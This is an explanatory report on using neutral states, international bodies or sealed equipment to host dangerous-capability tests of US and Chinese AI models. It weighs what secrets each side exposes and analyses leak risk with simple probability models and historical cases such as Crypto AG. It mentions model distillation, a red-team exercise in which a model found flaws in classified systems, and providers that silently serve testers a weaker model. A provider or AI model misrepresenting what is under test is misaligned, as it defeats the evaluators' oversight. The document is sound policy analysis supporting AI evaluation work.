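# Neutral hosts and intermediaries for testing AI models between rival powers

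## Why a third party is proposed for tests between rivals

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software or working through the problems someone building a biological weapon would face, and score its responses. Companies evaluate their own models before releasing them, and several governments have set up testing bodies, usually called AI safety institutes.

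The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, and each has reason to care how the other's would score in tests. A model that finds unknown flaws in software, or that its operators can no longer control, endangers hospitals and power grids in both countries, whichever one built it. But any serious test of a rival's model means getting close to something the rival wants to keep secret. Proposals for an intermediary address this problem by placing a third party between the two powers during a test. The intermediary could be a neutral state, an international body, an independent testing organisation or sealed equipment. The owning side is the power or company whose model is being tested, and the relying side is the rival that wants to be able to believe the result.

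### What each side has to hide

What a test can establish depends on how much access the testers have to the model. Query access is permission to send inputs and read outputs, which is about what a paying customer has. Deep access can also include the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and change), the model's internal states while it works, details of its training, or a version without safeguards.

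In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. MacCarthy and Schonander explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that Fable is a version of Anthropic's Mythos model that blocks sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. If a foreign tester asks Fable for help with a cyberattack and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguards held against that one request. A government planning its defences wants to know what the model could do without them, because a thief with a copy of the weights could remove the safeguards.

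The side that owns a model has good reason to refuse deep access, because a leading model costs billions of dollars to train and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Query access is safer but still carries a risk, since a company can collect a better model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that on 8 September three US agencies formally accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models. China called the accusation groundless.

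The relying side also has secrets to protect, though they get less attention. Only someone who knows a good deal about nuclear weapons can write a good test of whether a model would help to build one, and a reader of the questions can work out what the writer knows. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. An executive order of June 2026 added a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for cyberattack ability. The benchmark is classified out of concern that published thresholds could reveal how the United States conducts its own cyber operations, including offensive ones. Secrecy also matters because a developer who has seen the questions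 can train the model to get the score the developer wants.

Direct testing puts either the relying side's questions or the owning side's model weights at risk. If the test takes place in the owning side's laboratory, its engineers can read the questions. If the owning side instead sends its model to the relying side's laboratory, the relying side has the weights. Testing over a network keeps the weights with the owner, but the owner can still log every question, and the tester cannot be sure which model is answering.

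### The jobs a third party could do

A third party can do four different jobs. The simplest is to provide a building, computers and a legal system that neither rival controls. The country that does this is called the host state. The second is to keep the model's weights, the test questions or both in custody, so that neither rival sees the other's secrets. The third is to run the test, which means loading the model, asking it the questions and judging its answers. This takes skill, because an unskilled tester can miss abilities that the model has and report a dangerous model as harmless. The fourth is to certify the result, which means telling both sides the outcome, in no more detail than they have agreed on, and vouching for it.

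Different parties can take on different parts of this work. A state can lend a guarded building without learning what happened inside, and an organisation can certify a test that it watched others run. How the work is divided affects exposure, the expected loss from secrets that a test lets others learn. An intermediary that only supplies the room knows almost nothing worth stealing, but one that keeps the weights and the questions and also runs the test knows the secrets both rivals were trying to hide, so intelligence services would want to recruit its staff.

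The candidates suit different roles. A neutral state can offer territory and law, and Singapore, which works to stay on terms with both powers, is an obvious candidate. An international body, which various people have called for, would have a mandate from many governments and could certify results with some authority. Independent testing organisations have the skill to run the test, but a private group has no army or embassy to guard what it holds. A sealed device would hold the secrets, run the test and release only an agreed answer. Nobody would need to see the weights or the questions, but somebody would still have to build the device, and both sides would have to believe that it does what its builders claim.

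MacCarthy and Schonander would say that the United States and China don't need a third party, at least for now. They want the US–China talks to stay a regular exchange of methods between technical experts, with each side describing how it finds and reduces risks. They call this approach "parallel", a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, because neither government tests its models, or holds one back, on condition that the other does the same. Neither side would have to trust the other's test results, so an intermediary would have no role.

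The need for a third party arises when one government wants to act on a claim about the other's models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite and disagree with, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. A government that accepts such limits will want to know whether the other is complying, and exchanging advice on testing methods will not establish that.

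### Open Chinese weights, closed American models

The two powers start from different positions. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, China's models are almost all open, meaning that the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An American tester can run such a model on its own machines, test it with secret questions, examine its internal states and remove its safeguards without asking the developer or telling anyone. This provides most of what deep access offers, except the details of training. It also removes the problem of protecting both sides' secrets, since the developer has already published the weights and the questions never leave the tester's building.

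The US government has tested Chinese models without Chinese cooperation or an intermediary. In September 2025 its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI rated them behind the leading American models and found them much easier to turn to harmful uses.

A Chinese institute could do little to test the leading American models in return, because the companies that make them keep the weights and sell only query access, which they do not always offer for their most capable models. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, it shared the model with selected partners so that they could repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander count 150 partner organisations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese, and report that Anthropic's chief executive,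 Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. The order would presumably also have restricted access for an intermediary abroad, such as a testing laboratory in a neutral country.

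The United States can learn much of what it wants about Chinese models by itself, so mutual testing through a third party would mostly open up American models. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers correctly point out that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, but people in Washington readily hear this as a bid for sensitive technology. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access to American models should stay off the agenda. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive".

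The American advantage has limits, though. Published weights let testers examine only the model the developer chose to publish, not one still in training or one that a company or an army keeps for itself. If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its best models, American testers would be as shut out as Chinese testers are now. Testing published weights also comes late, because nobody can recall the copies once they are out.

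A test run by one side also convinces only that side. CAISI is an arm of the US government, and Asia Society notes that its expertise ties it to sometimes politicised American assessments of Chinese companies. Beijing has no particular reason to accept CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek. When a model's weights are public, then, an intermediary is largely unnecessary for the first three jobs but is still needed to certify a result that both sides will accept.

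### Who does the testing now

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Asia Society calls it the largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models within the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or stop a release. The June 2026 executive order likewise encourages, but does not require, developers of models above the classified threshold to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

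CAISI's standing within the United States is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, over his past employment at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented the executive order. A side relying on public documents to follow American testing would then have had less information.

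The nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It resembles CAISI mostly in name, because it is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the research institute CAICT. According to Asia Society, the network does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, written with the consultancy Concordia AI. The Beijing Academy could be an awkward partner because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

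Legally required testing falls under another Chinese body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. It requires security assessments from companies that develop large language models before it clears their services. But it mainly oversees online content and data, and Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in the risks of advanced models and has authority over them. Asia Society also finds no Chinese equivalent of CAISI's close working relations with American developers.

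An intermediary needs someone on each side to hand over the model, agree on the questions and receive the result. The American centre that knows how to test cannot compel anyone to take part, and it is unclear whom the intermediary would contact in China. The two countries' testers also barely know each other. US officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

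### Where official contact stands

The first government talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed. Accounts of what went wrong differ. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society regards the American team, too, as generalists who lacked the technical capacity or authority for the subject. The one concrete understanding from that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

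The present effort grew out of trade negotiations, which is why the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, speaks for the American side. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session was held during that month's trade talks. Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put the next round in November. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for the technology. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*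 (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Evaluations are meant to find dangers before they lead to the kind of incidents the channel would report.

Bessent came closest to the subject of testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices means sharing methods of testing, without letting either side examine the other's models. Even this may have been a mainly American hope, as China's public summary of the dialogue did not list checks before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A preview by a Chinese commentary account, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan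 Tantian), in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave three likely topics: a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger part in AI governance for China and other countries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article does not mention testing models.

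It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month, and by early December no public report had confirmed a session separate from the leaders' summit. The next occasion is a fourth Trump–Xi meeting, expected in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of the announcements provides for either power to test the other's models, or for a third party to do so on their behalf. Intermediaries such as Concordia AI connect Chinese and Western safety researchers in unofficial talks, but there is no public record of any intermediary testing closed models for both blocs.

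## What a test exposes, and how an intermediary changes the sum

Suppose an American company lets a laboratory in a third country test its newest closed model, on the understanding that the Chinese government will get the result. The company sends the weights, the Chinese government sends some of the questions, and the laboratory's staff run the test and write it up. The tests that companies already allow at home show fairly well which secrets the laboratory would hold at each stage.

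### From delivery to report

| Step | Secrets present | Whose they are | Who could copy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the model | Weights, the software that runs them, any version without safeguards | Owning side | Couriers, network administrators, whoever operates the computers |
| Arrival of the questions | Dangerous test questions, answer keys, the score that would cause alarm | Relying side | Laboratory staff, and the owning side's engineers if they attend or see the logs |
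| Preparation | Methods for drawing out the model's full ability, details of its training and safeguards | Testers and owning side | Anyone with an account on the test machines |
| The test itself | Answers, internal states, weaknesses in the model or in outside systems | Owning side, and the owners of any system with a weakness | Testers, machine operators, anyone who reads the logs |
| Scoring and report | The full record of the test, the verdict | Both sides | Graders, translators, the report's readers |
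| Afterwards | Leftover copies, what the staff remember, the staff's names | Both sides and the laboratory | Former staff, their next employers, intelligence services |

How much of this the laboratory holds depends on its level of access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets testers query the model and sometimes see its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further on the testers' own data. White-box access covers all the internal states, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes the weights.

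A tester with grey-box access may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from the next-word probabilities. With white-box access, a determined tester might reconstruct some of the weights without receiving the file. The owner can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and giving testers tools to inspect it over a network. But then the relying side has to trust that the servers are running the right model, which may not be true even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions some providers that swap in a weaker version when their machines are overloaded, without telling the testers.

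Test questions can reveal more than knowledge of weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that estimating the danger AI cyberattacks pose to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. For example, a Chinese test question about breaking into a dam's control system would reveal something about Chinese dams to anyone who read it.

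Testers also bring methods for getting the best performance out of a model, a skill known as elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers later built this technique into their reasoning models. A method that a tester invents to find the worst a model can do may also help build a better one, so either rival would want it.

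Running the test creates new secrets. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the attacker (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The record of that exercise is presumably a good guide to breaking into those systems, and an intermediary that had run the exercise would now have that record.

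The report can be very short. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI told METR, a non-profit testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, without handing over those results. But the people who run a test remember much more than they write down. Charnock and colleagues worry about this even with friendly testers, who review several companies and may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Between rival powers, a list of the laboratory's staff would also be worth stealing, because it would name some of the very few people who had seen both the inside of an American model and the questions of Chinese weapons experts.

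### Why tests are harder to share than rules

Bucknall and colleagues look at four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared equipment. They consider researching verification methods and writing shared protocols less challenging than sharing infrastructure and evaluations.

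They think evaluations are unlikely to advance AI much directly, since testing a model does not improve it. But elicitation methods can strengthen a rival's models, tests of cyberattack ability involve secret knowledge, and joint testing may require privileged access to the model and the test equipment, either of which a partner could tamper with. They suggest that rivals still pursue evaluations but concentrate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That may be a sensible place to begin, but a government that fears a rival's model could help someone build a weapon will learn little about that risk from a test for bias.

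An intermediary could keep the test questions from the owning side and the model's weights from the relying side. But the relying side would still learn from the report roughly how good its rival's model is, and the intermediary's equipment would give a saboteur something new to tamper with.

### The arms control version of the problem

Arms control negotiators faced the same problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both sides would save money by doing so. They argue that fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. States often refuse to do this because the inspectors would see other things as well.

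They model this as a bargaining game between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also not give the monitoring state so much military advantage that this state would do better to break the agreement, by attacking or by arming in turn, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible if the minimum is below the maximum, but if it is above, no level of openness will work, even though both sides would gain from an agreement.

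The problem disappears when a state can monitor its rival from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on air and land forces, which would have needed inspections. China's published weights are a little like the warships, because other states can examine them without an inspection.

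The two conditions clashed in Iraq. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors who saw enough to rule out weapons would also have seen how to get past his guards.

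Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when inspectors have to look closely and when other secrets are next to what they are inspecting. Both conditions apply to leading AI models. A deep test requires very close access, and the file that contains a dangerous ability also contains everything that makes the model commercially valuable.

An intermediary can monitor a state without passing everything it sees to the rival. Coe and Vaynman name as one possible remedy a third-party monitor that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying, which in principle "averts the trade-off altogether". In practice, they say, it could fail because a state suspects the monitor of bias and does not believe its reports, or because the state fears that its adversary has infiltrated the monitor, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected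 Iraq.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring never gives the monitored state an advantage over the monitoring one. This assumption fits AI badly, because the state whose AI is being tested can gain an advantage if it learns the questions and elicitation methods. An intermediary therefore has to keep both sides' secrets, which is harder than the job Coe and Vaynman describe.

Even a monitor that leaked nothing might go unused, because rivals might never negotiate an agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) puts the question of why adversaries negotiate at all ahead of how they would monitor an agreement.

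### When an intermediary lowers the exposure

Some simple algebra shows when the owning side gains from using an intermediary. Call its exposure from direct testing D. This covers everything it expects to lose when the rival runs the test, including any loss from distillation. If an intermediary runs the test, the exposure becomes

R + qM

where R is the loss from what the report reveals, M is the value of what the intermediary holds, and q is the chance that those holdings reach the rival. The intermediary lowers the exposure if R + qM is less than D, which means that q has to be below (D − R) / M.

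If D = 5, R = 1 and M = 100, in arbitrary units, the break-even value of q is (5 − 1) / 100, or 4%. With a 2% chance of a leak, the company's exposure is 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than the 5 it would face with direct testing. With a 10% chance, its exposure is 1 + 10 = 11, more than twice that of direct testing.

M is much larger than D in this example because developers give a trusted tester more access. NIST (2026) says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. No company would send such a version to a rival's laboratory. If the intermediary had only the access that the rival would have had, M might be about 5 and the break-even would be 80%, so using an intermediary would make sense even if it were more likely than not to leak.

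A supporter of intermediaries could fairly object that the example compares a deep test with a shallow one. If the rival ran the deep test itself, it would have the weights, D would be about 100, and the break-even would be 99%. So the case for an intermediary is very strong if the alternative is a deep test by the rival, and much weaker if the alternative is a shallow one. The formula also leaves out the value of the test. Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss dangerous abilities, and a government might accept more exposure for a result it can rely on.

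Estimating q is hard for a laboratory that does not exist, but restricted access has leaked before. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. They were able to use the model, which is a much smaller loss than if they had obtained its weights. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. These were hobbyists, whereas an intermediary between the United States and China would have to keep out professional spies.

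The value of q also rises the longer the secrets stay on the site, because a thief has more time to take them, but more time also makes for a better test. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025.

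An intermediary that does its job well will also attract more customers. CAISI, with its five developers, has already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If an intermediary served five companies, each company's M might stay at 100, but its q would rise because an intelligence service would put more effort into a building that also held the other four companies' secrets.

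The formula so far counts only leaks to the rival. The host state could also take the secrets to help its own companies or intelligence service, and the rival might never see them. This separate loss needs its own term. If there is a 2% chance that the host does this, and it would mean a loss of 50 for the owner, the exposure rises by 1 and the break-even value of q falls from 4% to 3%. Taking the secrets is also easier for the host than for a foreign spy, because the host already controls the territory and the law.

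The relying side has to make the same calculation for its questions and elicitation methods. An arrangement can lower one side's exposure while raising the other's, which gives the more exposed side good reason to refuse it.

### Three custodians instead of one

One way to reduce q is to keep any single body from holding everything. Cryptographers can split a file into shares so that a fixed number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Suppose three custodians each have a 10% chance of a break-in.

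If every custodian holds a full copy, a thief needs to rob only one of them. The chance that all three stay safe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of a leak is 27.1%. If each holds a share and any two shares are enough to rebuild the file, the chance of a leak is 2.8%, which is 2.7% for exactly two break-ins (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) plus 0.1% for three. If the thief needs all three shares, the chance is 0.1%. With R = 1 and M = 100 as before, the exposures for these three arrangements are 28.1, 3.8 and 1.1, compared with 11 for a single custodian and 5 for direct testing.

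The large figure for full copies helps explain why restricted access still leads to leaks. When Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 companies, the security executive David Lindner told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access and that every addition made a leak more likely. If each of 40 companies had just a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 33%.

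If a secret is split among three custodians and the laboratory needs all three shares, any custodian can stop the test by losing its share or refusing to hand it over. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the test has a 27.1% chance of failing. Splitting also protects the model only while it is in storage. To run it, somebody has to reassemble the weights on one machine, unless the custodians can split the computation as well.

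A more serious problem is that the low figures hold only if break-ins are independent, meaning that robbing one custodian makes it no easier to rob the next. If half of each custodian's 10% risk came instead from a weakness they all share, there would be a 5% chance of one attack opening all three. The last column below shows the extreme case, in which any attack that opens one custodian opens them all.

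| What the thief needs | Independent break-ins | 5% chance that one attack opens all three | Every attack opens all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one full copy | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| Two of three shares | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three shares | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

The shared weakness makes losing all three shares fifty times more likely. The exposure becomes 1 + 5 = 6, which is worse than direct testing. Adding a fourth or fifth custodian with the same weakness would hardly help, because the 5% would remain.

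Three custodians in three countries can easily share weaknesses, since they may buy the same chips, run the same software and hire the same contractor. A major intelligence service can also target all three at once. A theft in one place can make the next one easier. The group that gained access to Mythos guessed where to find it online, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

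The custodians should therefore have as little in common as possible. If the scheme needs all three shares, the owning side could hold one itself. A thief would then have to steal the owner's share too, but the owner could block any test it did not like.

### Trusted third parties as security holes

*The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) describes an ideal third party. Everybody sends their inputs to God, who works out the answer, returns it and reveals nothing else. In the formula, q would be zero, and there would be no greedy host to worry about. Szabo complains that real systems have to rely on humans and often treat them as if they were God.

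Szabo made the argument at more length in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), which suggests replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a substitution he credits to other researchers. A company that trusts a laboratory with its weights is vulnerable to the laboratory. In his view, a designer who adds a trusted third party passes the security problem to someone else instead of solving it.

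His main example is the certificate authority, a business that vouches for the identity of websites. Szabo had helped build one. The encryption software cost users a few dollars, while a certificate could cost several hundred. The process for checking identities was also far more vulnerable to attack than the encryption. Most of the expense came from people, because an organisation that others depend on needs controls on its staff, and those controls do not get cheaper as computers do.

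Szabo thinks established third parties such as Visa are valuable but too specialised to take on a very different job, and that building new ones is costly and risky. An intermediary for testing AI models between rival powers would be a new one. He also recommends leaving a small security hole open when plugging it would require a third party. By that reasoning, the two sides should test directly if doing so exposes little.

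The usual reply is that a concentrated risk is easier to guard against. A single site can have vetted staff, few entrances and one set of logs to watch, whereas direct testing leaves each side's secrets in a building that the other controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a "mutually trusted data center", secure enough for all parties to be confident that it will not leak what runs there. The paper also suggests preventing a model's weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring the site closely.

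The weights of a large model are a huge file, while its answers are short texts, so a slow connection can carry the answers and still make the weights hard to steal. If the site's only outside connection carried one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, and someone should notice. This limit would not protect the test questions, which a member of staff could memorise. For staff, Charnock and colleagues recommend controls that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person's job requires, and records of who opened which file.

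This reply is persuasive if guarding lowers q enough. In the example above, cutting q from 10% to 2% would make a single custodian better than direct testing. But Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and think work on it has to start early. An intermediary also has less to lose than the company whose model it tests, so it may spend less on guards than the company would. If the weights leaked, the intermediary might lose its reputation or close, while the company would lose a model that had cost billions of dollars.

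Both rivals would also want to inspect the security before they sent anything. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre may learn what kinds of security systems it uses, and a rival's experts could use that knowledge to plan a break-in.

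## Neutral states as hosts

The least ambitious role for a neutral state is to provide only a room for testing. The state's officials have to keep out anyone unauthorized, including their own police and intelligence officers, while the model weights and test questions are in the building.

### What a host supplies

A host needs fairly little hardware and power. A common type of AI server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. A one-terabyte model just fits on one of these servers and fits comfortably on two. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts. Testers who set a model long tasks will want to run many copies at once, but even a hundred servers would need only about a megawatt, less than many factories use. Switzerland could offer much more than that. *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*, published by About Switzerland,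 describes the country's Alps machine as one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers.

The legal side is harder. The host has to admit engineers and officials from both rivals, and it can wreck a test by refusing any of them a visa. In 1988 the United States, as host of the United Nations, refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. The parties also need a court or an arbitrator to decide who pays if the weights leak. Under ordinary law, a prosecutor with a warrant could seize the servers, or a competitor suing the model's owner could ask a judge for the test logs.

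States protect international organisations from the host's authorities and courts through a headquarters agreement, a treaty between the organisation and its host. Typically, host officials may enter the premises only with the director's consent, though the agreement presumes consent if there is a fire. Nobody may search the archives, sue the organisation or prosecute its staff for their official work. Switzerland's 2007 Host State Act lets its government grant such privileges to intergovernmental bodies and a few other kinds of institution. A commercial testing company would not normally qualify, so the two powers would probably have to create a body to do the testing.

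Immunity can stop court officers from seizing the organisation's property, but it does not prevent theft. It can even weaken security, because if a staff member sold the test questions, the host's courts might be unable to try that person until the organisation waived their immunity.

### Arrival, test and erasure

The weights would arrive encrypted, either on drives carried by courier or over a network. Customs officers can normally open shipments, so the agreement would have to bar them from opening this one. Stealing the weights at this stage would gain a thief little, since the side that owns them would still have the key. The servers are a bigger worry because both sides would want to inspect them before the test, and neither would want to leave the other's technicians alone with them.

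The dangerous period starts when the owner supplies the key and the machines load readable weights into memory. The laboratory's staff and observers from both rivals may then be in the room. The host's guards can stay outside, but somebody has to repair the cooling and replace broken parts. Nothing that has touched the weights could leave, including failed drives, which manufacturers often take back from ordinary data centres under warranty.

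After the test, the model's owner wants to see the drives shredded, but the side relying on the result wants evidence kept in case of a dispute. Any rerun would need the same model, so the site could keep a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can calculate. The hash would show whether a file supplied later was identical to the original, but nobody could reconstruct the model from it. The test logs are a harder problem because they contain both sides' secrets, and a hash is no substitute for reading them.

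### Crypto AG and the host's own spies

All of this assumes the host keeps its word and the machines are what they seem. Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, sold cipher machines to governments that wanted to protect their messages without buying from a superpower. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had moved the business from Sweden after the Second World War, and Swiss neutrality was a large part of the company's appeal.

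In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. American codebreakers influenced the design of the company's machines so that they could read most customers' messages, while a few favoured governments got secure versions. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina and Egypt. The BND left in 1993 and the CIA in 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

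Many governments kept buying from the company despite warnings. In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he apparently knew nothing about the real owners.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported later in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The service had benefited from this knowledge and for years had not told the ministers it answered to. A government hosting a test site can likewise sign a headquarters agreement in good faith while one of its agencies is working with a foreign partner.

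Swiss neutrality helped sell the machines but did not protect the buyers. Customers relied on the company being Swiss instead of inspecting the machines, which most of them lacked the skill to do. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they were suspicious of the company's Western ties. Chinese officials considering a Swiss test site will remember this.

A modern host would have the same problem with its servers. It would almost certainly have to buy American or Chinese AI chips, and neither power trusts the other's. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building in any backdoors.

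### Pressure from a larger power

A host can also keep a promise for decades and then yield to foreign pressure. From 1934, Swiss law made it a crime for bankers to reveal their customers' affairs. In February 2009, after the United States pursued Americans who were hiding money at the Swiss bank UBS, the bank paid $780 million and handed over some customers' names. That August, Switzerland agreed to give the United States details of about 4,450 accounts. A Swiss court found the disclosure unlawful in January 2010, but in June the Swiss parliament approved the agreement, which gave it the legal force it had lacked.

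A headquarters agreement is a stronger commitment than a banking law, because a host that breaks it wrongs an organisation backed by other states. But the United States would care more about the weights of its best model than it did about unpaid tax. It can also use other forms of pressure, such as tariffs. In August 2025 it put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it cut to 15% after a deal in November.

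Either power could also bypass the host through the company that supplies its servers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US courts order American cloud companies to produce data they control in any country. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. A host that rented servers from a company in either country would expose the data on them to that country's law.

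A power can leave a neutral institution instead of pressuring its host. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna in the early 1970s so that scientists from East and West could work together on shared problems such as energy and pollution. Scientific bodies from twelve countries, rather than their governments, became its members by signing a charter in London in October 1972. The American and Soviet academies paid equal shares. Austria, neutral since 1955, restored a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg and rented it to the institute for a token sum.

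In 1981 a senior Soviet official at the institute left amid accusations that he worked for Soviet intelligence. Western officials also worried that Soviet staff could use the institute's telephone links to reach computers in the West. The Reagan administration, which was cutting budgets and had little enthusiasm for scientific cooperation with Moscow, stopped paying the American share. The US National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership at the end of 1982, and Britain's Royal Society withdrew too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American seat with private money, and the institute survived.

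Staff at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria built a computer model of acid rain, called RAINS, which showed how sulphur from one country's power stations damaged another country's forests and lakes. Negotiators from both halves of Europe used it to draw up their 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. They could accept its results partly because anyone could examine how it worked.

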